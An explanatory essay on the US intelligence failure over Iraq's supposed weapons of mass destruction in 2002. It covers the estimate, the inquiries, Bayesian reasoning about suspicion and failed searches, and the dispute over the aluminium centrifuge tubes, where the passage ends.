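# The Iraq weapons intelligence failure and the reading of ambiguous evidence through suspicion

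## What was estimated, what was found and who investigated

In October 2002, five months before the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, the US intelligence agencies told policymakers in an estimate titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team organised by the Pentagon and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), searched the country for more than a year and found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active programme to make them. In the letter that opens the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the commissioners told George W. Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

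The Bush administration had cited these weapons as its justification for the war, so the error did lasting damage to American credibility. It has also drawn unusually close study, because investigators can seldom compare what an intelligence service believed about a secret programme with what was there.

### The estimate and the agencies behind it

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative written judgment that US intelligence agencies make together on a national security question. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the procedure. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, which then reported to the Director of Central Intelligence, manages the drafting. Analysts from the agencies argue over the text, and an agency that cannot agree writes its dissent into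 the document. The heads of the agencies then approve it.

An estimate usually takes three to six months to produce, but the one on Iraq took less than three weeks. Congress was debating whether to authorise military action, and several senators wrote to ask for an estimate. The agencies had never devoted one to Iraq's weapons programmes, as the Senate committee's staff point out in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the same report. Work began by 12 September, and the agency heads approved the text on 1 October. To save time, the drafters took language from existing papers and skipped the usual review by outside experts. The council's vice chairman later said that such experts would only have been "an amen chorus". Haste explains only part of the failure, though, because according to the WMD Commission the agencies had made most of the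 fundamental errors, and passed them on to policymakers, well before the autumn of 2002.

Only a few of the fifteen US intelligence organisations recur in this history. The CIA had the most influence, and its specialists on foreign weapons worked in a centre called WINPAC. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) served the Pentagon and ran its own service for collecting reports from human sources. The Department of Energy was the government's main source of nuclear expertise. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC) was the authority on conventional weapons such as rockets. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) dissented from the central nuclear judgment. Two UN bodies, UNSCOM from 1991 to 1998 and UNMOVIC from November 2002, inspected Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled nuclear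 inspections.

In the estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002), the agencies graded some of their conclusions by confidence. They expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it had no nuclear bomb yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They put no percentage on either grade. In estimates from 2007 onwards, the agencies defined moderate confidence to mean, roughly, that the information was credible and plausible but lacked the corroboration for a higher grade. Confidence in that sense describes the quality of the evidence, while a word such as "probably" describes the chance that the conclusion is true. Readers in 2002 had to work out for themselves how the two were related.

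### The claims and the findings

Most agencies judged that Iraq had started to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme at about the time the inspectors left in December 1998. They thought it could build a weapon within several months to a year if it got fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs) from abroad. Their chief evidence was an Iraqi attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were parts for uranium centrifuges and the Energy Department thought were rocket casings. They also cited purchases of magnets and machine tools, efforts to reassemble the staff of nuclear scientists, and activity at suspect sites. The Energy Department agreed that a nuclear programme was under way, but not that the tubes were evidence of it. INR accepted neither the argument about the tubes nor the conclusion that Iraq had restarted its programme. Its head believed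 that Saddam Hussein still wanted a bomb and was making "at least a limited effort" to get one, but found the evidence inadequate to conclude anything more.

The Survey Group concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme after 1991. Work on centrifuges had essentially ended that year, and the ability to resume it had decayed as the economy declined and scientists left for better prospects abroad. According to the WMD Commission's account of these findings, the searchers found only one offer of uranium to Iraq in that period. A Ugandan businessman approached the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi in 2001, and the embassy told him that Iraq did not deal in such materials because of the sanctions. INR therefore came closest to the truth, although it still credited Iraq with more activity than the Survey Group could find.

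The agencies were more certain about biological weapons. They had earlier judged that Iraq could have them, but in October 2002 they wrote that it did, and that most parts of its programme were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. They also believed that Iraq had mobile plants that could produce, within three to six months, as much biological agent as it had made in total before that war. Iraq had admitted to making some 30,000 litres in that period. The claim about mobile plants rested almost entirely on the account of one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story.

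The Survey Group judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its hidden biological weapons and agent soon after the Gulf War. Iraq kept a production plant at Al-Hakam until UN inspectors demolished it in 1996, which effectively ended its ambitions for large-scale production. Some small-scale work continued under the Iraqi intelligence service, but the searchers found no direct evidence of work for military purposes after 1996. They also found no mobile plants. Coalition forces had captured two trailers in the spring of 2003, which the CIA at first presented as probable biological plants, but the Survey Group concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built them to generate hydrogen.

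The agencies wrote that Iraq had renewed production of mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin, cyclosarin and VX. They estimated that it probably held at least 100 metric tons of chemical agent and possibly as much as 500, "much of it added in the last year". Earlier in 2002 they had estimated 10 to 100 tons. They began the sentence giving the new range by admitting that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile.

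Iraq had no stockpile of chemical weapons. It had destroyed its undeclared ones in 1991 without telling the inspectors, and the Survey Group found no credible sign that it had resumed production. The Group investigated 11 sites where analysts thought they had seen chemical munitions being moved. It inspected the two with the strongest indications in depth and found no such munitions at either. It also interviewed 30 of about 60 leading Iraqi chemical weapons scientists, all of whom denied having worked on chemical weapons since 1990. Their denials prove little by themselves, but they were consistent with the state of the factories, many of which were running at less than half capacity.

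The agencies also judged that Iraq was developing small unmanned aircraft "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent", and that these could threaten the United States if someone brought them close enough. Air Force intelligence dissented and thought reconnaissance was the more likely purpose. The Survey Group concluded that the more advanced of Iraq's two drone programmes was for reconnaissance and the other was for electronic warfare. It found no evidence that Iraq meant the drones from either programme to carry biological agent, or that Iraq had a suitable dispenser.

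The agencies were right in one judgment, that Iraq was deploying ballistic missiles that could fly beyond the UN limit of 150 kilometres. They also believed that Iraq had kept up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles, but the Survey Group concluded that none had remained after 1991. Technical sensors outside the country cannot show what a chemical plant is for, but they can answer some questions about missiles, which the WMD Commission suggests is why the agencies did better on them.

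The agencies were less wrong about Saddam's intentions than about his weapons. They had told policymakers that he already had such weapons, when he only hoped to have them again one day. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, quotes the Survey Group's finding that he wanted to end sanctions "while preserving the capability to reconstitute" his weapons.

The Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence commissioned the Survey Group, according to its second leader, Charles Duelfer, in *Finding the Truth*. Both men's organisations stood to gain if it found weapons, which is a reason to trust its failure to find any. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the Survey Group's first leader, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that he had found remnants of programmes, including a clandestine network of laboratories, but no weapons. Duelfer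 took over in early 2004 and published the main report that September. In his final addendum of April 2005, which CBS News covered, he wrote that the investigation had "gone as far as feasible".

The Survey Group could not determine what had happened to hundreds of old chemical munitions, and coalition forces kept recovering some. The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, holds an April 2006 US assessment of these finds. The recovered munitions dated from before the Gulf War, so they do not support the claim that Iraq had resumed production or built up a new stockpile.

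Part of the correct answer was available before the war. Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) recounts that Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council about two weeks before the invasion that his inspectors had "found no evidence" of a revived nuclear programme. The other UN inspectors had found no chemical or biological stockpiles. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* notes, however, that they could not account for all of Iraq's old weapons.

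| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1991 | The Gulf War ends and UN inspections begin. Iraq secretly destroys chemical and biological weapons. |
| August 1995 | Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and former head of his weapons industries, defects. Iraq then admits that it had made biological weapons. |
| December 1998 | Inspectors leave Iraq after Saddam obstructs their work. |
| 2000–2001 | Curveball's reports reach Washington. Iraq tries to buy the aluminium tubes. |
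| 1 October 2002 | The US agency heads approve the estimate. |
| November 2002 | UN inspectors return. |
| March 2003 | The United States and its allies invade. |
| July 2004 | The Senate committee publishes its report. |
| September 2004 | The Survey Group publishes its main report. |
| 31 March 2005 | The Commission reports to the President. |
| April 2005 | The Survey Group publishes its final addenda. |

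### The inquiries and their limits

The Senate committee began its review in June 2003. Its staff interviewed more than 200 people and received over 30,000 pages of documents in answer to almost 100 requests, on top of some 15,000 pages that the agencies had handed over at the start. To guard against hindsight, they tried to disregard what searchers had since found in Iraq until they had worked through the prewar material. The committee examined whether the underlying intelligence supported the estimate's conclusions. It left the estimate's accuracy outside the report's scope because the Survey Group had not finished its work. It decided that for most of the major conclusions the agencies had either overstated the intelligence or gone beyond it, but that the intelligence did support the judgment on missile development.

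The Senate report has two gaps. The White House refused to hand over the relevant issues of the President's Daily Brief, the President's morning intelligence digest, so the senators could not fully establish what the agencies had told the country's leaders. The report also does not cover whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence. The committee left that question to a second phase, which it did not complete until 2008.

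President Bush created the WMD Commission by executive order in February 2004 and named Laurence Silberman, a federal appeals judge, and Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, as its chairmen. The Commission could read the articles on Iraqi weapons in the daily briefs. Because it reported after the Survey Group, it could also compare each prewar claim with the result of the search, which it took as given. But it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. Its findings therefore concern why the agencies were wrong and have little bearing on how the government decided to go to war. Both inquiries also took evidence on the separate dispute over whether officials pressured the analysts.

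Britain held its own inquiries. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a review that compared the intelligence the British government had gathered and used before the war with what the Survey Group was finding. He reported in July 2004, and the Commission drew on his work. Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, was much broader and covered the decision to go to war, the conduct of the campaign and its aftermath.

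### How far evidence should move a belief

Being wrong is not the same as reasoning badly. The Senate committee conceded as much when it wrote that an analyst can do meticulous work "and be completely wrong". To tell the two apart one needs a standard for how much a given piece of evidence should change a belief, and probability theory supplies it in Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

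new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

In an example with invented numbers, an analyst thinks a country is as likely as not to have a secret weapons programme, which is odds of 1 to 1. The analyst then receives a kind of report that would turn up for 60 per cent of countries with a programme and 20 per cent of countries without one. The report is three times as likely if the programme exists, so the likelihood ratio is 3 and the new odds are 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100 such countries, 30 of the 50 with a programme and 10 of the 50 without one would produce the report, so 30 of the 40 reports, or 75 per cent, would come from countries with a programme.

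The likelihood ratio depends on both hypotheses. If a report is just as likely from a country without a secret programme as from a country with one, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however well the report fits a secret programme. Iraq had built such weapons before and lied about them, so an analyst in 2002 could reasonably start with high odds, and the WMD Commission did not fault the agencies for suspecting that Iraq still had them. A single wrong forecast does not prove poor judgement either, since a forecaster who says 75 per cent should be wrong one time in four. The commissioners complained that the agencies could have been "less wrong" with the evidence they had, and should have been more candid about how little they knew.

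An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of several reports only if each report adds information that the others lack. Ten reports that repeat one informant's story should move the odds barely more than the first report alone.

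## How a reasonable suspicion became one that no evidence could overturn

US analysts started in 1991 with the hypothesis that Iraq was hiding weapons, and by 2002 they were treating it as a presumption. A hypothesis is a claim that someone means to test. This one deserved a high prior belief, which is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the next piece of evidence. Even a very high prior belief can still be open to change. A presumption is a claim that people treat as true until someone disproves it, so the burden of proof falls on the other side. Courts deliberately presume that a defendant is innocent because they would rather free some guilty people than jail innocent ones. US analysts never made a similar decision to presume that Iraq had weapons.

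### The nuclear estimates from 1990 to 2002

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. According to the WMD Commission, they reasoned this way because they had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme. A declassified CIA study finished in March 1991, and since posted by the National Security Archive, gave much the same date.

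Defectors and other sources revealed an Iraqi nuclear programme that went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization". Iraq had been working on several ways of enriching uranium and had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. Analysts learned that Iraq could hide a large programme from them, and that they had been wrong to be reassured when they saw little sign of one. According to the WMD Commission, this discovery influenced their judgments through the early 1990s and afterwards.

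| Date | What the agencies judged | The evidence they had |
|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | Iraq would probably have no bomb until the late 1990s. | No sign of a formal, coordinated programme |
| 1994 | Iraq was determined to rebuild its programme in secret, but had not begun. | Iraqi attempts to evade and deceive inspectors |
| October 1997 | Iraq needed five to seven years to make fissile material, and might already have started. | No firm evidence of a start |
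| 1999 | Iraq had more opportunity for secret work now that the inspectors had left. | No specific evidence of a start |
| December 2000 | Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps. | No firm evidence of a start |
| October 2002 | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a bomb within the decade, but was unlikely to have one before 2007 to 2009. | Aluminium tubes, other dual-use purchases, the movements of scientists, activity at suspect sites |

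A joint committee of the agencies' nuclear specialists wrote the assessments of 1994, 1997 and 1999. In 1994 they predicted that Iraq would probably choose gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and would work hard to conceal them. The analysts therefore expected to find centrifuges, and to have difficulty finding them, seven years before anyone reported the aluminium tubes.

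In the 1997 assessment, the specialists estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years from the time it restarted nuclear work, assuming some foreign help. They had no firm evidence that it had restarted, but six years had passed since the Gulf War, and they honestly admitted that they could not be certain whether the starting point lay in the past or the future. Taken literally, this odd admission meant that Iraq might have nearly finished or might not have begun. Human sources did not settle the matter. In 1998, some described low-level theoretical research, and others said that all nuclear work had stopped.

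After December 1998 the evidence got worse. The agencies had depended on the UN inspectors for information about Iraq. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that from then on the agencies had no human source inside the country reporting on its weapons. They worked from satellite images, scraps of information about purchases, and the accounts of people who had left Iraq. Most of what they knew about the weapons programmes in September 2002 dated from before the Gulf War. In the October 2002 estimate they admitted that they knew "even less" about the current state of the nuclear programme than they had before that war.

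Their belief nevertheless grew stronger. They had some reason for this, because new evidence arrived, beginning with the tubes in March 2001. But everything that Iraq was buying also had an ordinary industrial or military use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, Senate investigators went through some 45,000 pages of documents without finding one "unambiguous" piece of intelligence that Iraq was still producing illicit weapons. The National Intelligence Council later observed that during 2002 analysts also worried about being surprised again, as they had been in 1991.

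The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and began to photograph ammunition depots that it had not regularly covered before. Analysts did not know how far the coverage had grown, and were alarmed by what they took to be new and increased activity. As the WMD Commission explains, much of the apparent increase may simply have come from having more pictures.

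The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) judged that before 2002 the intelligence agencies had a generally accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes but overestimated its chemical and biological ones. It suggested two possible reasons for the overestimate. Analysts may have supposed that Iraqi production would keep growing regardless of inspections and sanctions, and they may have presumed that any weapon still existed unless they had absolute proof of its destruction.

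### The burden of proof changes sides

The WMD Commission did not fault the analysts' initial suspicion, which rested on Iraq's use of chemical weapons, its past concealment and its failure to account for stocks it had declared. The Commission objected that over time the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and that analysts then began to ask for proof that Iraq did not have weapons.

US policy may have made the shift harder to notice. Washington held that Iraq had to prove that it had disarmed. This made sense as diplomacy, since Iraq was under a UN obligation to disarm and had a record of lying about it, and a government can keep sanctions in place until it gets such proof. But the burden of proof had no bearing on how likely the weapons were to exist. The commissioners wrote that the agencies should have applied a more objective standard than the policymakers did.

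The clearest evidence that the standard of proof had shifted comes from the nuclear analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons centre. They told the WMD Commission that, given Iraq's past deception and its attempts to buy possible centrifuge parts, only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

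The Senate committee found that analysts and collectors tended to assume that sources who denied the existence of weapons programmes were lying or did not know, and that sources who reported such programmes had provided valuable information. A former manager of the CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons said that, looking back, he thought the agency had discounted the denials as the Iraqi party line. A witness who denied the programmes was therefore unlikely to change the WINPAC analysts' minds, because the denial itself would have made them doubt the witness.

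Hussein Kamil, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, defected in 1995 and gave valuable information about its forbidden programmes. According to the political scientist Robert Jervis in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Kamil also told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programmes were moribund. His account could not rule out that Iraq had restarted them after 1998, but it contradicted the belief that Iraq had kept its old stocks. Jervis could not explain why the agencies paid it so little attention, or why the later inquiries did not address the question.

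The presumption also shaped the search for new information. The officers who recruited and questioned human sources had instructions to find out how many weapons Iraq was making and where it hid them, but none to find out whether it had any. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information about Iraqi weapons programmes, which made them more likely to find some, true or false. Jervis contrasts this with British practice in the Second World War. When British intelligence received early reports of a new German weapon, it worded its questions to other agents neutrally so as not to reveal what it expected to hear.

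Reports that someone well placed had seen nothing suspicious seldom circulated widely, because field officers had little reason to send them and analysts had little reason to file them. The Senate staff encountered this problem in October 2003, when they asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted the agencies' conclusions about Iraq. The agencies replied in early November that they were working on the request and had meanwhile found six more volumes of material supporting the conclusions. They delivered the contrary material later that month.

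Nobody in the agencies seriously examined the possibility that Saddam had given up his weapons. Jervis notes that opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world did not explain his behaviour correctly either. Under Bayes' rule, leaving a possibility out of the analysis amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and later evidence cannot raise it because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. An analyst who had given it even, say, 5 per cent could have revised that estimate as evidence came in.

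### Whether "group think" is the right name

The Senate committee concluded that analysts, collectors and managers suffered from a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active and growing weapons programmes, which it attributed to "group think". It said they examined few alternatives, gathered information selectively, felt pressure to conform and rationalised together. The agencies had procedures for challenging a settled view, such as red teams assigned to attack a conclusion. The committee found no evidence that anyone had used these procedures to question whether Iraq had active programmes.

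Yale psychologist Irving Janis coined the term "groupthink" in 1972. When the Senate report came out, the Los Angeles Times (2004) explained that Janis was describing cohesive, homogeneous groups whose members value unanimity more than a realistic appraisal of the alternatives. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine, he arrived at the idea during a seminar on the psychology of small groups.

Jervis objects that the senators' diagnosis of groupthink is incorrect if taken literally. Many of the people working on Iraq were relatively isolated, and the groups that did meet were often large and had changing membership. They also argued fiercely about the tubes and the drones, which a group trying to preserve harmony would have avoided. He allows that the senators used the word loosely to mean a general pressure to conform. But agreement does not show that anything has gone wrong, because people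 often agree for good reasons, and he suspects that intelligence successes involve as much agreement as failures do.

The objection is sound, and the views of foreign intelligence services further support it. Services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active programmes, though they were not part of any close-knit American team. The WMD Commission attributes some of this agreement to the services' habit of sharing reports without identifying the sources, which allowed one source to convince several governments. Much of the rest needs no special psychological explanation, because analysts who had never met could start from the same ten years of Iraqi lies and separately reach the same presumption. The committee's own phrase, "collective presumption", therefore describes the problem better than "group think", and loosening up a few close teams would probably not have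 solved it.

### Expected deception as an answer to every objection

Analysts had good reason to expect denial and deception. Iraqi officials generally admitted to an activity only when inspectors confronted them with direct evidence, and they sometimes moved materials and records out the back door as inspectors came in the front. The Soviet Union, which had hidden its own biological weapons programme from the West, had trained these officials.

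According to Jervis, analysts mistakenly treated Iraqi deception in 2002 as a given instead of a hypothesis to be tested. They could then use it to explain away almost any contrary evidence. When Iraq said that the aluminium tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story". When satellite images contradicted Curveball's description of a site, analysts supposed that Iraq had staged the scene. In his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell quoted intercepted orders telling Iraqi bases to remove all traces of forbidden weapons. US officials took these orders as proof of continuing deception, although an army trying to show that it had disarmed might have given the same orders.

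Even the agencies' doubts implied that Iraq's weapons programmes were larger than the agencies could show. In the October 2002 estimate, they wrote that they were probably seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's weapons efforts because of its vigorous denial and deception. The Senate committee found that the intelligence did indicate that Iraq was hiding some activity, but did not clearly show what it was or why Iraq was hiding it. Analysts had assumed that Iraq had weapons programmes and was deliberately concealing them. They used each assumption to support the other, so they could attribute the deception to the programmes and still explain why nobody could see them.

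In a memorandum quoted by Jervis, the CIA treated the failure to find Iraq's mobile biological plants as evidence that they were hidden. The agency said it was stepping up its efforts to find them, but that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". When Saddam agreed to let inspectors return in the autumn of 2002, analysts judged that he did so partly because he was confident he could conceal his programmes. If he had refused, they would surely have counted that against him as well. The WMD Commission wrote that analysts had built a theory about the tubes that "almost could not be disproved", and that description also fits their broader belief that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

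Analysts could have tested the assumption of deception by asking how the evidence would differ if the weapons were absent rather than well hidden. Mobile anthrax factories would need safety measures, for instance, and Jervis notes that there was no sign of any. The agencies also made a large effort to question Iraqi scientists around the world, with negative results. The scientists might have been lying, or Iraq might have run its programmes through people the agencies had never heard of, but analysts should have written these explanations down as claims that someone could check.

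### What an empty search is worth

The memorandum correctly stated that when a search fails, any weapons that do exist are more likely to be well hidden. But it left out that a failed search may also mean there are no weapons.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst gives a 40 per cent chance that a country has weapons and has hidden them well, a 40 per cent chance that it has weapons and has hidden them badly, and a 20 per cent chance that it has none. Inspectors then carry out a search that is certain to find badly hidden weapons and certain to miss well-hidden ones. If they find nothing, that rules out badly hidden weapons and leaves the other two possibilities in the same ratio as before, 40 to 20.

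| Possibility | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, well hidden | 40% | 67% |
| Weapons, badly hidden | 40% | 0% |
| No weapons | 20% | 33% |
| Weapons of either kind | 80% | 67% |

After the failed search, the chance that the country has well-hidden weapons has risen from 40 to 67 per cent, while the chance that it has any weapons at all has fallen from 80 to 67 per cent. An analyst who reports only the first change will be accurate but will leave policymakers more worried when they should be somewhat less so.

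The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If there are weapons, the probability of an empty result is one half, because the analyst thought any weapons were as likely as not to be well hidden. If there are none, an empty result is certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5, and the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. If the search had any chance of finding the weapons, the ratio is below 1 and an empty result must lower the odds.

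An analyst also cannot reasonably expect to become more confident no matter what the inspectors report. In the example, the search has a 40 per cent chance of finding weapons, which would raise the analyst's belief to 100 per cent, and a 60 per cent chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 67 per cent. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is the starting 80 per cent. If finding weapons would have strengthened the case against Iraq, finding none had to weaken it.

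The better a search is, the more an empty result should weaken the case. Suppose the starting odds are again 4 to 1 and each search has the same chance of finding weapons if they exist, independently of the other searches. After 20 empty searches, the odds are 4 times the twentieth power of the chance that a single search misses existing weapons.

| Chance that one search finds existing weapons | Belief in weapons after 20 empty searches |
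|---|---|
| 1% | 77% |
| 5% | 59% |
| 10% | 33% |

If each inspection had a 10 per cent chance of finding any weapons that existed, an analyst who began 80 per cent sure of their existence should end up thinking that they probably do not exist. If the chance was 1 per cent, the analyst's belief should hardly change. It would fall to 50 per cent at a detection rate of a little under 7 per cent. Someone who remained strongly convinced after so many inspections that found nothing would therefore have to believe that each inspection was close to worthless, and should be ready to defend that belief.

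Repeated failed searches are much stronger evidence if they are independent of one another. If one method of concealment defeats every inspector in the same way, the twentieth failure adds almost nothing to the first. In the earlier example, repeating the same search 20 times would leave the belief at 67 per cent, because that search could never find well-hidden weapons. To lower the belief further, the inspectors would have to try something else, such as new sites, new methods or different witnesses.

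### Iraq had hidden programmes before

In the analysts' defence, the chance of detection really was low. Iraq had fooled everyone about its nuclear programme before 1991. It then declared and handed over only a small portion of its banned weapons, as the inspectors wrote in a briefing (UNSCOM, 1998). For more than four years after the war, it insisted that its biological work had never gone beyond research. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, the public version of the October 2002 estimate, drew on this record and attributed Iraq's years of obstruction to its determination to keep a sizeable part of its arsenal. Iraq in fact had other reasons for obstructing inspectors, but in 2002 this was the obvious explanation.

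Iraq's history does justify a high prior belief that it had weapons programmes. Jervis remarks that analysts would have read the intercepted orders Powell quoted quite differently, and with good reason, if they had come from Canada. He thinks that even analysts who made no mistakes in 2002 would have concluded that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stockpile. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit against Saddam, where the more probable story wins, but says the agencies wrote as if they could convict him in a criminal court. The Los Angeles Times reported that John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, similarly told reporters in July 2004 that the judgments had been "not unreasonable" when the agencies made them.

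But the same history also shows that concealment from inspectors could fail. A CIA paper on the US Defense Department's GulfLINK website, *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Biological Agent Exposure*, describes how Iraq's biological weapons programme was exposed. UN inspectors uncovered Iraqi purchases of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Largely because of this, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had run an offensive programme and had produced thousands of litres of agent. Inspectors had found traces of a real programme in a little over four years, even though the government was determined to hide it. The failure of November 1990 happened before UN inspectors had begun to search Iraq for hidden weapons, so it is a poor guide to whether a programme could stay hidden once they had.

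The defence is stronger for the years from 1999 to 2002. With no inspectors in Iraq and no source of its own there, the United States had little chance of detecting a hidden programme, so its failure to find one was only weak evidence that none existed. An analyst could reasonably have kept roughly the belief that the evidence had supported in 1998, and perhaps have become somewhat more suspicious because Iraq was freer to cheat. But the lack of access was not evidence that the programmes had grown.

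Jervis says the analysts "overlearned" from 1991. People who have made an embarrassing mistake take such care not to repeat it that they become more likely to make the opposite one. The Senate committee thought the attacks of September 2001 had probably strengthened this tendency, since critics had just blamed the agencies for failing to connect scattered information about the plot. No one had been blamed in either case for reporting a threat that did not exist.

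### The inspections of November 2002 to March 2003

The return of the inspectors gave the agencies a chance to test their suspicion. UNMOVIC, under Hans Blix, and the IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, resumed work in late November 2002 with wider powers than the earlier inspectors had held. On 7 December Iraq submitted a 12,000-page declaration claiming it had no current weapons programmes. According to the National Security Archive, senior US officials quickly rejected the claim. Blix and ElBaradei reported periodically to the Security Council on their findings and Iraq's cooperation. France, Germany and Russia argued that the inspections were working and should continue, while the United States and Britain said that Iraq was still failing to disclose its activities. The invasion on 19 March 2003 ended the search after less than four months.

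In that time the inspectors found no stocks of banned chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. In the October 2002 estimate, the American agencies had named the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute as a plant that could produce biological agents under civilian cover. UN inspectors visited and found no evidence of such work. The Senate committee reports that analysts discounted this result because they thought the inspectors were relatively inexperienced at dealing with Iraqi deception. IAEA inspectors investigated the aluminium tubes and found that everything they saw in Iraq was completely consistent with Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for artillery rockets. The CIA responded with reports suggesting that Iraq was fooling the IAEA, and gave few details of the IAEA's findings.

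Searching a site that an agency has named is a better test than visiting a random building, because the agency has said where the evidence should be. Suppose that, if the analysts were right about Amiriyah, even inexperienced inspectors had a 50% chance of noticing something there. Finding nothing should then have halved the odds that the claim was true. It should have lowered the odds that Iraq had a biological programme at all by less, since the work could have been going on elsewhere.

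Caution was reasonable. Jervis cites Lord Butler's British review, which found that the inspectors had time to follow up only about half of the leads Britain had given them, and the United States may not have passed on everything it knew. A small chemical stockpile could have escaped a search of this length. A nuclear programme would have been harder to miss because it needs more specialised equipment than chemical or biological work does. The inspections should therefore have lowered belief in the nuclear programme a good deal, and belief in hidden chemical shells less.

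Neither the American nor the British agencies made such a reassessment. The Butler review called their lack of interest in the inspectors' results "odd", and Jervis agrees. He suspects that many analysts had by then realized war was coming and stopped examining the evidence very carefully. The agencies' treatment of the inspectors also seems inconsistent with their earlier practice, since until 1998 they had relied on UN inspections for much of their best information about Iraq. In the winter of 2002–03 inspectors were back inside the factories, with more freedom to search. When they reported finding nothing, the CIA's analysts concluded that Iraq had deceived the inspectors.

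## Aluminium tubes and drones that had more than one possible use

In the October 2002 estimate, most US intelligence agencies called Iraq's pursuit of aluminium tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. CIA nuclear analysts told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the tubes were the main reason for their judgment. Analysts could measure the tubes, whereas much of the other evidence on Iraq was hearsay or blurred pictures. The WMD Commission therefore judged the mistake about the tubes more harshly than most. It considered their purpose a largely technical question, and the agencies either knew the important facts or could have found them out.

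### Why a centrifuge needs strong, precise tubes

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and bomb makers usually want that share to be around 90 per cent. The two kinds behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant separates them by weight. It first turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. A molecule of this gas weighs just under 1 per cent less if it contains uranium-235.

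A gas centrifuge spins this gas inside a thin upright cylinder called the rotor. The heavier molecules crowd a little more towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Operators draw off the richer gas and feed it into the next machine. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links thousands of them into a chain called a cascade and runs them continuously for years.

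A faster rotor separates the gas better, but it must not burst. In a thin-walled tube, the stress from spinning equals the metal's density multiplied by the square of the wall's speed. Wall thickness does not affect this stress, because a thicker wall has more metal to bear the load but also more metal to hold in place. Designers therefore look for a material that is strong for its weight, and they keep the wall thin to reduce the load on the bearings and motor. The wall must also be very even. A rotor as narrow as the Iraqi tubes would have to turn about 90,000 times a minute, so that its inner surface moved slightly faster than sound. At that speed, a small unevenness causes vibrations that can wreck the machine.

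The body of a small solid-fuel rocket has to contain the pressure of the burning propellant and still be light enough to fly. A gas centrifuge rotor also has to be strong and light, so the same aluminium alloy can suit both.

### The order and the two camps

The first reports that Iraq wanted tubes of 7075-T6, a very hard aluminium alloy, reached Washington in March 2001. According to The New York Times, Iraq planned to buy 60,000 of them from Hong Kong. Each was to be 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with a wall 3.3 millimetres thick. Iraq also wanted the tubes anodised (given a protective oxide coating) and shipped in wax paper so that they did not touch. In June 2001, authorities in Jordan seized a shipment of about 2,000, and US analysts obtained samples.

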